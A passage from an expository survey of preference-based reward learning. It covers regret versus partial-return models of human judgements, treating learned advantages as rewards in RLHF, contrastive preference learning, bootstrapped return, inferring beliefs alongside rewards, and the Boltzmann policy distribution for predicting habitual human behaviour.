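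Training people to use partial return made their answers fit the partial-return model better, but the rewards learned from those answers were worse. The researchers attribute this to the model's identifiability problems. A good fit is therefore not enough if the answers lack the information needed to learn the reward.

Participants who had learned to calculate regret didn't apply it in the new task, and they reported more difficulty concentrating than those who had learned partial return. Even so, the regret model fit the preferences of untrained people better than the partial-return model fit the preferences of people trained in partial return. People seem to judge decisions naturally, even though calculating regret is tiring.

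A further experiment added tunnels that moved the vehicle to a random exit, so that a good decision could have a bad outcome, or a bad decision a good one. The question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was supposed to make people judge by the change in expected return, but it moved their answers significantly towards the regret model. This suggests that wording matters, but researchers can't yet predict its effect reliably.

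Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also suggest deliberately collecting judgements based on both partial return and regret. In a lottery, for example, judgements by partial return show that winning is better than losing, while those by regret show that buying the ticket was a mistake.

### Mistaking advantage for reward

Most learners still assume partial return, and they often work well. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, offer an explanation. Both models have the form

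P(σ₁ preferred to σ₂) = logistic(Σ g over σ₁ − Σ g over σ₂),

with β absorbed into g. The learner fits a function g to the answers and calls it the reward. If people actually judge by regret, g is the advantage.

With the exact advantage, this mistake doesn't change the best policy, because the advantage is the reward with V = 0 from the previous section. The most an agent can earn from any state is then 0, so the Q-value of an action is just its advantage:

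Q(s, a) = A*(s, a) + γ × 0 = A*(s, a).

The agent thus has the same optimal policies as under the true reward, whatever discount factor it uses. It also learns faster, since the immediate "reward" already includes all the information it needs about the future. In simulations on 100 grids, an agent trained on learned advantages needed less experience than one trained on the true rewards. But as before, such a reward can fail in a new environment.

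The learned advantages can also all be wrong by the same amount, because comparisons of equally long segments don't determine a constant added to every advantage. In the earlier task, where each step has a reward of −1, a step away from the goal has an advantage of −2 and a step towards it has 0, so going away and coming back totals −2. If the learned advantages are all 1.5 too high, this loop totals +1. An agent that treats them as rewards can then go round the loop forever and collect an unlimited total. An agent that takes the action with the highest learned advantage in each state still heads for the goal, since 1.5 is more than −0.5.

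Errors in the other direction make the total reward around every loop negative, so the agent tries to end the task as soon as it can. This is harmful if the task should continue.

Knox and colleagues tested this account in 1,080 runs on 90 small grids, varying the amount of data, segment length and noise level. Each run compared an agent that treated the learned advantage as a reward with one that took the highest-valued action. They predicted that if the best loop had a positive total learned advantage, the first agent would do worse in tasks that should end and better in tasks that shouldn't, and the reverse if the total was negative. The agents' performance differed in only 75 runs, and 73 of these fitted the prediction. In the other two, both agents were close to optimal.

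The mistake is often harmless, but when it matters, an accidental constant determines whether the agent keeps going or stops. Including steps after the task ends, with their reward fixed at 0, reduces the bias but does not remove it. Knox and colleagues therefore warn against treating their results as a reason to trust the partial-return model.

### Comparisons of language-model replies

In reinforcement learning from human feedback for language models, people usually compare single replies to the same prompt, so each segment is one step long. The developers of ChatGPT and Llama 2, among others, treated the learned score as a reward and trained the model to maximise it one reply at a time. This is equivalent to setting γ to 0, even though an early reply in a conversation can affect later ones.

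Knox and colleagues argue that the regret model justifies this practice better. If annotators prefer the reply that would lead to the best conversation, the learned score is an advantage, and maximising it one reply at a time is exactly right for any discount factor. This reinterprets the score without changing the computation.

The difference would matter if developers began to add up scores over a whole conversation. Annotators might prefer a clarifying question to a hasty answer because the question will lead to a better answer later. A learner that assumes partial return would assign the reward to the question itself. If errors made the scores for such questions positive on balance, a model trained on the total could keep asking them and never answer.

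This reinterpretation is coherent, but the evidence that people judge by regret comes mostly from experiments with delivery vans in small grids. Annotators who read a single reply may have no clear idea of the best possible conversation. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the idea to unfinished chains of reasoning, and argues that people judge these by how they are likely to continue and by comparison with the best possible result.

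### Learning a policy without a reward

If comparisons already reveal advantages, a learner may not need a reward at all. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, turn this into a method by using the soft version of the advantage, which equals (1/β) log π(a given s). A segment's score is then

(1/β) Σ γ^t log π(a given s),

where t counts the steps from the start of the segment. With β = 1 and no discounting, the odds that a person prefers one segment to another equal the odds that a soft-optimal agent would take the actions in the first rather than those in the second. The learner can adjust a policy directly until it fits the answers, with no reward function and no planning.

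Hejna and colleagues prove that the method recovers the optimal policy from unlimited comparisons if people follow this model. Even with little data, the learned policy is optimal for some reward. The method also avoids the undetermined constant, since the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. With limited data, though, many policies fit equally well, and some put high probability on actions that appear in no segment. To discourage this, the method gives rejected segments less weight than preferred ones.

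Using the soft advantage changes the model of human preferences because it penalizes choices between equally good options. At a junction with two equally good footpaths, each has a probability of 1/2 and, at β = 1, a soft advantage of −0.69, although neither choice involves any regret in the original sense. A segment that passes several such junctions therefore scores lower than one along a road with no turnings. The delivery study tested regret based on Q*, so it doesn't directly support the soft-advantage model.

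Direct Preference Optimization, a popular way to train language models on comparisons without a separate reward model, is a special case. Hejna and colleagues obtain it by restricting segments to one step from the same starting state. Other papers, including *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025), have extended the method.

The main experiments on contrastive preference learning (CPL) used six simulated robot-arm tasks and 64-step segments from policies that succeeded about half the time. A well-trained program labelled the segments by estimated regret. With one comparison for every two segments, CPL beat the earlier methods on five of the six tasks. One of these methods, P-IQL, fits a score to the same comparisons and treats it as a reward. When learning from images, P-IQL took 16.5 hours and used 9.6 million parameters, while CPL took 10.2 hours and used 2.1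 million.

Because the labels followed the regret model, these results test the algorithm more than the assumption about people. Results with real human preferences were mixed. The method scored 109 against 89 for P-IQL on one simulated hopping task, but 48 against 72 on one walking task. Hejna and colleagues suspect that the walking labels don't follow the regret model, because a single person produced them using rules planned in advance.

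### Who acts after the segment ends

Regret based on Q* assumes perfect behaviour after each action, even if the agent in the recording is incompetent. Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, instead use the value of the policy π that produced the segment. The regret of a step becomes

V*(s) − Qπ(s, a).

Suppose one walker would make a detour at the flooded stream and another would wade. Each takes the path at the fork, and the recording stops there. Both segments have a regret of 0 under the original model, but the wader's segment has a regret of 1 under the new one, because taking the path is worth only 2 to someone who will wade.

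Cho and colleagues use soft values in their method. They prove that the difference between the optimal Q-value and Qπ equals 1/β times the expected discounted sum, over all later steps, of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between π and the optimal policy. A learner can therefore correct for a poor policy without knowing the reward. If every segment came from the optimal policy, the correction would be zero and the method would reduce to contrastive preference learning.

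Cho and colleagues tested their method on the same six robot tasks, using a mix of recordings from policies with success rates of 20% and 50%. With one comparison per segment, their method averaged 66% success, compared with 58% for P-IQL and 40% for contrastive preference learning. P-IQL did better than their method on three of the six tasks. It also beat contrastive preference learning on all six, which contrasts with Hejna and colleagues' results. Cho and colleagues note that their own labels may be noisier.

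A program again produced the labels, so the experiment doesn't show that people take account of the policy behind a recording. To do so, a viewer of the two path segments would have to know which walker she was watching. The learner also needs to know the policy. When it had to estimate the policy from the recorded actions, its performance fell only slightly on data from one policy but substantially on data from a mix of policies.

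*SP3O* (2026) tries to reduce what the viewer must know by using a model that lies between partial return and regret. The model includes a form of Q-function, so it can distinguish segments with equal partial returns, but it doesn't require her to know the advantage of every action. The paper suggests that she can learn enough about how the environment works by watching the segments.

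## When the person's Q-function rests on mistaken beliefs

Models of choice based on Q* or regret assume that the person knows how the world works. In practice, she acts on her believed Q-values, which depend on both what she wants and what she expects to happen.

Suppose a person can either take a sure reward of 1 or try a door with a prize behind it that is worth 2 to her. She thinks the door opens with probability 0.9, so her Q-value for trying it is 1.8. At β = 1 she tries it 69% of the time. In fact the door opens with probability 0.3. An observer who knows this, and assumes that she knows it too, solves 0.3 × R = 1.8 for the prize's value R and concludes that the prize is worth 6 to her.

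This error is worse than the ambiguity from potential shaping, which does no harm until the environment changes. A robot that infers the prize is worth 6 will try the door for her. That earns her 0.6 on average instead of 1, even in the environment where the robot watched her.

Her choices at the door reveal only the product of her belief and the prize's value, so a belief of 0.3 and a prize worth 6 explain those choices exactly as well as the true pair does. The table shows which further choices would distinguish these two explanations. Each percentage is how often she takes the first option.

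| Choice | Believes 0.9, prize worth 2 | Believes 0.3, prize worth 6 |
|---|---|---|
| The door, or a sure 1 | 69% | 69% |
| The door with two such prizes behind it, or a sure 1 | 93% | 93% |
| The prize itself, or a sure 1 | 73% | 99% |
| The door with a reward of 1 behind it, or a sure 1 | 48% | 33% |

Doubling the prize doesn't help the observer separate the person's belief about the door from the value she places on the prize, because her choice still depends on the product of the two. Offering her the prize directly leaves only its value unknown, and putting a reward of known value behind the door leaves only her belief unknown. The observer could also ask her how often the door opens, provided that she acts on the belief she reports.

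### Bootstrapped return

In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) try to separate people's goals from their beliefs using comparisons of trajectory segments. In their example, a robot on a grid should reach a treasure quickly, and people disagree about whether a robot that leaves the grid on the left reappears on the right.

The effect appears in a corridor of ten cells, numbered 0 to 9, with the treasure in cell 9 and the robot in cell 1. Each step gives a reward of −1. Segment A shows one step left and segment B shows two steps right, so A has the higher partial return (−1 versus −2). A person who thinks about what comes next will also count the remaining steps to the treasure.

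| The person believes | Total steps after A | Total steps after B | Choice at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The left wall is solid | 1 + 9 = 10 | 2 + 6 = 8 | B, 88% |
| The corridor wraps around | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 + 4 = 6 | A, 98% |

Suppose the wall is solid but the person believes it isn't. A learner that represents the wall correctly and assumes the regret model can explain her preference for A only by assigning a large reward to the left end.

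Marklund and Van Roy instead score a segment by its bootstrapped return, where V is the person's own estimate of the reward still to come:

score = Σ r(s, a) + V(last state).

The logistic function takes the difference between two scores, as before. The learner fits r and V together and doesn't require V to satisfy a Bellman equation, so V can reflect the person's mistaken beliefs. The learner can then account for her optimism about cell 0 through V instead of r.

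To find out whether cell 0 is rewarding in itself, the learner can ask her to compare two segments that end in the same place, such as a step from cell 0 to cell 1 and a step from cell 2 to cell 1. V cancels and both steps have a reward of −1, so she picks each half the time. The learner can also use segments to find her belief about the door. A segment in which the door opens and she takes the prize scores 2, while one that stops with her hand on the handle scores 1.8. Dividing 1.8 by 2 gives her belief of 0.9 that the door will open. This is possible because segments include outcomes. Marklund and Van Roy point out that inverse reinforcement learning uses only a person's actions, which may not reveal whether she got what she wanted.

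### The alignment theorem

Their theorem concerns two sets of preferences. The first set ranks lotteries over infinite trajectories and represents what the person ultimately wants. The second ranks finite segments and is the one an experimenter can observe.

The first axiom requires that some reward function express the person's preferences over lotteries. She prefers one lottery to another when its expected discounted return is higher in the limit as γ approaches 1. In effect, she compares average reward per step and uses the accumulated difference in reward only to break ties.

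The second axiom connects the two rankings through a single imagined future, consisting of a policy and a set of transition probabilities, both of which may be wrong. The person must prefer one segment to another exactly when she prefers the first followed by that future to the second followed by that future. The axiom also requires that how often the imagined future visits each state in the long run not depend on where it starts.

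From these axioms, Marklund and Van Roy prove that some pair of functions r and V explains her preferences between segments, and that r ranks the lotteries correctly in every such pair.

The first part of the proof subtracts the average reward of the imagined future from every reward. The expected sum of what remains is finite from any state, and it serves as V. The second part takes two reward functions that both fit her preferences, and considers only segments that end in one particular state, so that V cancels. It rescales both functions to run from 0 to 1. Suppose they still differ on some action, with the first giving it 0.6 and the second 0.4. A long segment that repeats this action then scores higher under the first function than an equally long one that mixes the best and worst actions half and half, but lower under the second, so the functions can't both fit. The two functions can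 therefore differ only by a positive factor and an added constant.

The constant is harmless for infinite trajectories, which all have the same number of steps, but the delivery study showed that it can be harmful in tasks that end.

Marklund and Van Roy tested the method on a 5-by-5 grid with two simulated people who both wanted the robot to reach the top right corner and stay there. One believed the robot could pass through walls and reappear on the far side, so she valued every corner highly. Each person compared pairs of three-step random walks. The learner recovered the same reward from both people, even when no two walks in a pair ended in the same cell. But it needed about 15,000 comparisons, or 600 per cell, to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

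Making V two, four or eight times larger slowed learning considerably, because differences in expected future reward then outweighed differences in reward. Ending every segment in the same cell sped up learning, most of all when V was large. The simulated people followed the bootstrapped model exactly, so these experiments test the fitting procedure but don't show whether real people judge this way.

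### Testing the premises

The first axiom excludes impatience. Someone with γ = 0.9 prefers a meal worth 9 now to one worth 9.5 at the next step, but in the limit as γ approaches 1, the later meal is better.

The restriction on the imagined future excludes some beliefs about irreversible events. Suppose a person thinks that one state leads to a reward of 1 at every step forever, and another to 0 forever. She will prefer any segment that ends in the first state to any segment that ends in the second, however much reward the latter contains. No finite V can represent this preference, because a long enough segment ending in the second state can contain more reward than the difference in V between the two states.

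The second axiom is too strong in another respect. It excludes a person who judges by partial return, because V = 0 everywhere is consistent with an imagined future only if all rewards are equal. Marklund and Van Roy avoid this by adding a fictitious state with no reward and imagining that every segment leads there. The same method works for any finite V. Each state gets a fictitious exit with a reward of V(s), leading to a blank state where nothing more happens, and the person imagines that the robot always takes the exit. The long-run frequencies are then the same from every starting state. So once fictitious states are allowed, the axiom requires only that V be finite and depend only on the last state.

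Even that rules out a viewer who learns from what she watches. If a segment shows the robot bumping into the left wall, she should stop believing that the corridor wraps around, and her estimate of the future then depends on the whole segment. Marklund and Van Roy suggest extending the model to cover this kind of learning.

A more practical problem arises when the segments in each pair share a start state. The uniqueness proof compares segments that start in different states and end in the same one. Suppose instead that both segments always start in the same state and that moves have certain outcomes. Shape the reward with any potential Φ, adding Φ(next state) − Φ(current state) for each move, and subtract Φ from V. Then

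new score = old score − Φ(first state).

Both scores in a pair fall by the same amount, so no choice probability changes. Even unlimited comparisons then determine the reward only up to potential shaping. The learner could even set V to 0 and put all the person's expectations into the reward, which would be safe in the corridor but unsafe in a new building.

Random transitions reduce this ambiguity. If the same action can lead to two different states, comparing the two outcomes reveals the difference in V between them. A reward that depends only on the state, as in the simulations, also helps. But neither remedy is available when people compare two replies to the same prompt, because both segments start from the prompt and adding a reply to a conversation is deterministic. The comparisons therefore reveal only the sum of the reply's own reward and the value of the conversation it leads to.

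People may also consider the start state when the two segments begin in different states. In the delivery study, participants subtracted about half the value of the first state, whereas the bootstrapped model assumes that they subtract nothing. Setting Φ to half of V in the formula above shows that a learner that assumes bootstrapped return would fit such a person perfectly by adding half of every expected gain in value to the reward. Marklund and Van Roy propose adding a term for the start state to the model. But with deterministic moves, the new term can absorb Φ(first state), and the ambiguity returns for all pairs.

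### When people judge by another score

Marklund and Van Roy also ask what happens if the learner assumes the wrong score. They assume that data is unlimited and, where people judge by regret, that the learner knows the real transition probabilities. In the table, "yes" means the learned reward is certain to rank policies correctly.

| The person judges by | Learner assumes partial return | Learner assumes regret | Learner assumes bootstrapped return |
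|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
| Regret, with correct beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Regret, with wrong beliefs | No | No | No |
| Bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

The first "yes" is consistent with the failures Knox and colleagues proved for partial return, because segments here can be any length and tasks never end.

Bootstrapped return does at least as well as the others in every row. In the first row, the learner finds that V is 0. The bottom row shows why partial return is risky. Suppose one action has a reward of 0 and its segments end in a state the person values at 1, while another has a reward of 0.5 and its segments end in a state she values at −1. She prefers the lower-reward action 82% of the time. If such pairs are common enough in the data, a learner that assumes partial return ranks the two actions in the wrong order, even when her values are correct.

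In the second row, the guarantee holds only in the current environment, because the bootstrapped learner sets V to 0 and wrongly uses the advantage as the reward. The third row matters most for people with mistaken beliefs. If the person who believes in wrapping judges by regret, she sees moving left from cell 0 as a perfect decision. All three learners then produce a robot that pushes against the wall. Experiments by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that people tend to judge decisions, so we shouldn't assume this case is unlikely.

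### Inferring beliefs along with rewards

A Bayesian observer can infer a person's beliefs together with her goal. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) gives the joint posterior over her goal and successive beliefs as a product of the priors, the probability of each action given her belief and goal, the probability of each new state, and the probability of each belief given the state.

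The last factor can separate her beliefs from her goals because it describes how her beliefs depend on what she can see. Without it, only the prior can separate them, so an observer who begins with equal confidence in the two explanations of the door will still have equal confidence after a thousand choices. The paper assumes that the person knows the environment perfectly, which leaves only the goal and the state to infer.

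Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, use two stages instead. They assume a person chooses by soft Q-values computed with her own internal model of how actions change the state. First they watch her do tasks whose rewards they know, and fit the internal model that makes her actions most likely. Then they use this model to infer rewards in other tasks. In the door example, the first stage would put a known reward of 1 behind the door. She would try the door 48% of the time, which gives a belief of 0.9. In the second stage, dividing 1.8 by 0.9 gives the correct value for the unknown prize.

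One task with a known reward may not be enough to identify the person's internal model if that model is flexible. For example, any behaviour in a single navigation task is consistent with the person believing that every action leads straight to the target. Reddy and colleagues therefore use several tasks with different rewards and require the internal model to be the same in all of them. They also try restricting the model to outcomes that some real action could produce, so that a mistake means expecting one action to have the effect of another.

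In simulated grid worlds, ordinary maximum causal entropy learning failed to recover the rewards of people with badly distorted internal models. A two-stage method, which fitted the internal model first and then used it to learn the rewards, recovered them accurately. Estimating rewards and beliefs at the same time worked better than chance but much worse than the two-stage method.

Reddy and colleagues also had 12 people play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a falling craft onto a landing site. The fitted model had a slower game speed than the real game, which is consistent with players underestimating gravity. The researchers then built an assistant that worked out where the player expected each action to take the craft and chose the action that would come closest to that result in the real game. With its help, players crashed less and landed successfully more often. Their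 agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

This is encouraging but indirect evidence that the fitted beliefs were right. The assistant also reduced the craft's average speed by 30%, which might have made the game easier whatever the players believed. The study didn't test whether the method can recover a real person's unknown rewards.

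Economists face the same problem. Rawat and Rust point out that a policy can't determine both beliefs and rewards. In a grid with 25 cells and five actions, the person's beliefs alone contain 3,000 independent transition probabilities, but the policy provides only 100 numbers. The usual solution is to assume rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the actual frequencies. Methods that learn directly from recorded transitions without estimating probabilities also make this assumption, but less explicitly.

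Observing the person in a second environment, which earlier helped to identify rewards, is less useful here. It adds another set of unknown beliefs unless the observer knows how her beliefs in the two environments are related.

Beliefs become identifiable when the reward is known and the beliefs have a simple enough form. Rawat and Rust describe a 2025 study of professional tennis in which Anderson and colleagues assume that servers care only about winning the game. Under that assumption, the servers' choices of serve direction reveal how they think each direction affects their chances. Anderson and colleagues attribute the servers' suboptimal play to distorted beliefs. Rawat and Rust add that there is still little work on telling irrational beliefs apart from an inability to optimise.

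### People who are still learning

A person may correct her mistaken beliefs with experience. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer who watches a person still learning what is good, and who sees her actions but not her rewards.

In one model, the person chooses by the Boltzmann rule with a fixed β and her current estimates of the Q-values. The sum of her estimation errors must grow more slowly than the number of choices she has made, so her average error shrinks to zero. The observer knows β, there is no discounting, and the sum of the Q-values in each state is fixed in advance to set their overall level. He counts how often she has taken each action in a state and treats the frequencies as if they came from a Boltzmann chooser who already knew the Q-values.

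Suppose she believes the 0.9 figure for the door during her first 100 choices and then learns the true figure of 0.3. She now values trying the door at 0.6 and tries it 40% of the time. An observer who knows that the sure reward is worth 1 estimates the prize at 6 after 100 choices, 2.4 after 1,000 and 2.04 after 10,000. The choices she made under the mistaken belief stay in the average, but they distort the estimate less as later choices accumulate.

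Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general bound of this kind. If her total error grows like the square root of the number of choices T, the observer's total error grows at most like √(T log T), so with high probability his average error also goes to zero. The bound applies once she has tried every action, and it is divided by the probability of the rarest action. With two options that differ in value by 1 and β = 5, she takes the worse one 0.7% of the time, which makes the bound about 150 times larger. A similar result covers Q-values in tasks with several states, with each state weighted by how often she visits it. Recovering rewards from these Q-values also requires knowing the transition probabilities and the level of the Q-values in each state.

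Their other model drops the Boltzmann rule and assumes only that the person's average regret goes to zero. When the same choice repeats and the state doesn't change, the observer can do almost as well as the person by copying her previous action, but he can't learn much else. Someone who always picks the first option might strictly prefer it or be indifferent among all the options, and any method of estimating her rewards must be badly wrong in one of these cases.

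Both models assume that learning succeeds. A person who wrongly thinks a door never opens, and who rarely makes errors, may hardly ever try it and so may never find out that she is wrong. The guarantees don't apply to her until she finds out.

### Why behaviour alone is not enough

A person's beliefs, biases and errors all affect how her rewards lead to behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, combine them all in a "planner", a function that takes a reward and returns a policy. In their setup, the observer knows the person's policy completely and has to work out both the planner and the reward.

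Without assumptions about the planner, every reward function fits, because some planner turns it into the observed policy. At the door, the prize might be worth −2 and the sure reward −1, and she might tend to choose what she likes least. With a belief of 0.9 and β = −1, she tries the door 69% of the time, as before. Observing her in more environments doesn't rule this out, since the reversed planner fits there too.

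As mentioned earlier, a preference for simple explanations doesn't solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Any pair that fits can be used to compute the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. But three degenerate pairs are almost as simple as the policy:

- a planner that ignores the reward and always returns the observed policy, with a reward of 0 everywhere
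- a planner that maximises immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else
- a planner that minimises immediate reward, with the signs of those rewards reversed

The true pair of planner and reward probably needs a longer program, because it must specify how strong each of her biases is. Reversing both the planner and the reward also adds very little length, so we can't even tell from a preference for simplicity whether she wants something or wants to avoid it.

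Program length depends on the programming language, and the claim that the true pair is much more complex than the degenerate ones rests on informal evidence, such as the variety of human biases and disagreements about what is rational. Even if that claim were wrong, the problem of the reversed pair would remain in any reasonable language.

Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that the task is hopeless. People routinely judge what others want and where they go wrong, and they often agree, so they must share assumptions that don't come from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and ask how few would be enough. They see promise in a 2019 submission that starts with a noisily rational planner and adapts it to fit a person with systematic biases.

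The other methods in this section also make such assumptions. Marklund and Van Roy assume that people choose their preferred segment more than half the time, which excludes the reversed planner. Reddy and colleagues assume that they know the rewards in some tasks and that the person has the same internal model in the others. Armstrong and Mindermann's result doesn't contradict either method, because it applies to observers who assume nothing beyond simplicity. An experimenter can make the assumption of known rewards more nearly true by paying people to reach a goal, but it is harder to ensure that they bring the same beliefs to the next task.

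## Choosing a whole policy: the Boltzmann policy distribution

Some people take a slightly worse route every day. Suppose a walker's longer route to work has a return 1 lower than the shorter one, and β is 1. The action model predicts that she takes the longer route on 27% of days. She should then take it on all five days of a working week only about once in 700 weeks, and even after she has taken it four days in a row, the predicted chance for the fifth is still 27%. Lowering β can raise this chance only to 50%, at β = 0. Treating the whole week as one trajectory doesn't help either, because the exponential of the week's return is a product of separate factors for the five days, so the days remain independent.

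Laidlaw and Dragan call such consistent errors systematic suboptimality. The errors may come from a fixed bias, muscle memory or limited capacity to compute. In each case the person's past choices help predict her later ones, but a model that treats errors as independent can't use them. Laidlaw and Dragan therefore assume that she chooses one policy and then follows it, so each action is evidence about that policy.

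### A distribution over policies

The Boltzmann policy distribution gives a policy π the density

p(π) ∝ μ(π) × exp(β × J(π)),

where J(π) is its expected return and the base measure μ(π) is the weight it has before reward comes in. An observer who has seen the person take actions a₁ to aₙ in states s₁ to sₙ updates this with Bayes' theorem:

p(π given her actions) ∝ p(π) × π(a₁ given s₁) × … × π(aₙ given sₙ).

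The transition probabilities cancel because they are the same under every policy. To predict her next action, the observer averages π(a given s) over the updated distribution.

The two-route case is simple enough to solve exactly. Let p be the probability with which the walker's policy takes the longer route, and let the base measure be uniform, so that every p from 0 to 1 starts with the same weight. Always taking the longer route costs her 1 in expected return, so a policy with probability p costs her p. At β = 1 the density of p is then proportional to e⁻ᵖ, and the predicted chance of the longer route is the average of p:

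∫ p e⁻ᵖ dp / ∫ e⁻ᵖ dp = 0.264 / 0.632 = 0.42, with both integrals from 0 to 1.

This starting figure is higher than the action model's 27% because the uniform base measure gives a lot of weight to policies that mix the two routes fairly evenly. Each walk by the longer route multiplies the density by p, so after n such walks the density is proportional to pⁿe⁻ᵖ. The prediction rises to 61% after one walk, 71% after two, 77% after three and 81% after four. If she had taken the shorter route four times instead, it would have fallen to 15%. Laidlaw and Dragan illustrate their model with a similar commuter, who has three routes and takes route A for four days although route B is shorter. Their model predicts route A for the fifth day, while the usual model still predicts route B with high confidence.

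The prediction depends on how many times she has taken each route, not on the order. Suppose one walker takes the longer route for four days, then discovers the shorter one and takes it for the next four, while another alternates between the two for eight days. The model predicts a 48% chance that each will take the longer route on day nine. It is therefore better suited to people with settled habits than to people who are still learning.

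The β of a policy model also isn't comparable with the β of an action model. Expected return includes the reward a habit loses on every future occasion, while Q* includes only the loss from a single slip followed by perfect choices. If the longer route loses 1 unit of reward each day and γ is 0.9, always taking it loses a discounted total of 10. At β = 1, the policy model gives the longer route a 10% chance at first and 48% after the person has taken it four times. The action model gives it 27% in both cases. A modeller who switches from one model to the other has to fit β again.

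### What the base measure assumes

With more than two actions, Laidlaw and Dragan use a Dirichlet distribution as the base measure in each state. Its density is proportional to the product of π(a given s)^(α − 1) over the actions. The uniform case above has α = 1. A smaller α puts more weight on policies that nearly always take the same action in a given state, and a larger α puts more weight on policies that spread probability evenly across actions.

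The table repeats the two-route calculation for other values of α. Each percentage is the predicted chance of choosing the longer route when β times the total loss is 1.

| Base measure | No walks seen | After one longer walk | After four longer walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| α close to 0 | 27% | 100% | 100% |
| α = 0.2 | 33% | 79% | 95% |
| α = 1 | 42% | 61% | 81% |
| α = 5 | 48% | 52% | 63% |

When α is close to 0, almost every policy is deterministic, so a single walk reveals the walker's habit. When α is large, most policies are close to a coin toss, and neither the reward nor the walker's past choices affect the prediction much. Choosing α therefore means assuming how consistent people are. Laidlaw and Dragan chose α = 0.2 for most of their experiments, and it predicted people better than α = 1 did in all three test environments.

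Their base measure treats the states as independent, so a choice in one state helps predict a choice in another only because the expected return depends on both. For example, the walker from the earlier sections chooses between a road and a path and may meet a flooded stream. With only her four deterministic policies and β = 1, the policy model gives her a 65% chance of choosing the path. If a friend drives her to the stream and she wades across, that chance falls to 50%, because the path is worth less to someone who wades. If she makes the detour instead, it rises to 73%.

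If two choices contribute separately to the return, as the route to work and the route to the shops might, the density is a product of one factor for each, and neither choice is evidence about the other. But Laidlaw and Dragan motivate their model partly by observing that people take similar actions in similar states. A walker who keeps to main roads wherever she is going has such a habit, and the base measure doesn't express it. The neural network that approximates the distribution may still carry some habits from one state to another, because it uses the same weights for every state.

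### Approximating the distribution

In a realistic task, a policy assigns action probabilities in each of a vast number of states, so no one can integrate over all policies directly. Laidlaw and Dragan therefore approximate the distribution in three steps.

They start with a neural network that takes a state s and a vector z of random numbers and gives the probability of each action. Each value of z corresponds to a different policy. To sample a policy, they draw z from a standard normal distribution and keep it fixed for the whole episode, which links a person's choices across states and over time. The vector had 2 entries in their simplest environment and 1,000 in the others.

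Next they train the network so that its distribution over policies, q, comes close to the target. They minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence from q to p, which is the same as maximising

average of β × J(π) + entropy of q,

where the average is over policies drawn from q. The constant that normalises p drops out, so nobody has to compute it. The first term rewards policies that do well, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm can improve it. The second rewards variety, but it is intractable for a distribution over so many dimensions.

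They solve this by rewriting the entropy. Apart from a constant, it is minus the divergence between q and the normalised base measure. To estimate that divergence they train a second network, called a discriminator, to tell policies drawn from q apart from policies drawn from the base measure. It gives each policy a score d(π), and training minimises

average of log(1 + exp(−d(π))) under q + average of log(1 + exp(d(π))) under the base measure.

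For any one policy, setting the derivative to zero gives exp(d(π)) = q(π) / μ(π), with μ normalised. The best score d(π) is therefore the log of this density ratio, and its average under q is the required divergence. The policy network then maximises the average of β × J(π) − d(π). At the optimum, d(π) equals β × J(π) minus a constant, so moving probability from one policy to another can't increase this average.

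In practice the discriminator receives only ten states and actions from each policy, because with more it could separate the two sources too easily and training became unstable. The chosen direction of the divergence heavily penalises the network for producing policies that are very unlikely under the target distribution. It penalises the network less for leaving out some plausible policies, so an observer may be unable to recognise some plausible habits because the network never produces them.

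The last step is to predict the person's next action, which can be done in two ways. One method infers a distribution over z from the person's past actions, with a separate normal distribution for each entry of z. It is slow and can't represent a case in which two quite different values of z fit equally well. In the other method, which avoids inferring z, Laidlaw and Dragan sample 50,000 policies, generate one trajectory from each, and train a transformer, a neural network for sequences, to predict the next action from everything before it. The transformer learns to do the Bayesian update without any human data. In the two-route case, such a network would be trained on many simulated walkers with different values of p, and would learn that four longer walks are followed by a fifth 81% of the time.

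The policy distribution took more computation than a single policy. It also needed a fairly high β, because most possible policies in a large task get almost no reward. Laidlaw and Dragan set β to 10, the lowest value they found that didn't bring the return close to zero.

### Predicting what people do next

The first test used a small grid with an obstacle in the middle. An agent repeatedly walks to an apple tree in one corner, picks an apple and carries it to a basket in the opposite corner. After training, one entry of z controlled which side of the obstacle the agent passed on its way to the tree, and the other controlled which side it passed on the way back. One would expect real people to have these habits, and the method found them without examples.

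Laidlaw and Dragan then simulated people who each had a usual direction for each leg of the trip. A "consistency" between 0.5 and 1 determined how often they took it. The policy distribution predicted the most consistent people especially well. It also predicted people who chose a direction at random on every trip better than the usual Boltzmann model did. The simulated people never turned back halfway, and the policy distribution could learn this from their behavior, while the Boltzmann model kept predicting reversals. Since the researchers built the simulated people to have habits, the experiment mostly shows that the approximation works.

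The main test used recordings of people playing Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks prepare and deliver soup together. Carroll and colleagues had collected these recordings in three kitchen layouts: Cramped Room, Coordination Ring and Forced Coordination. Each episode lasted about three minutes. At every step, the models predicted a player's next action from the game so far. Their score was the cross-entropy, the average negative log of the probability they gave to the action the player actually took, so lower is better.

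Laidlaw and Dragan compared four kinds of model:

- behaviour cloning, which learns to imitate people from a separate set of human recordings
- self-play, a policy trained to score as highly as possible with a copy of itself
- the usual Boltzmann model, with the true reward of the game
- the policy distribution, with the same reward and no human recordings for training

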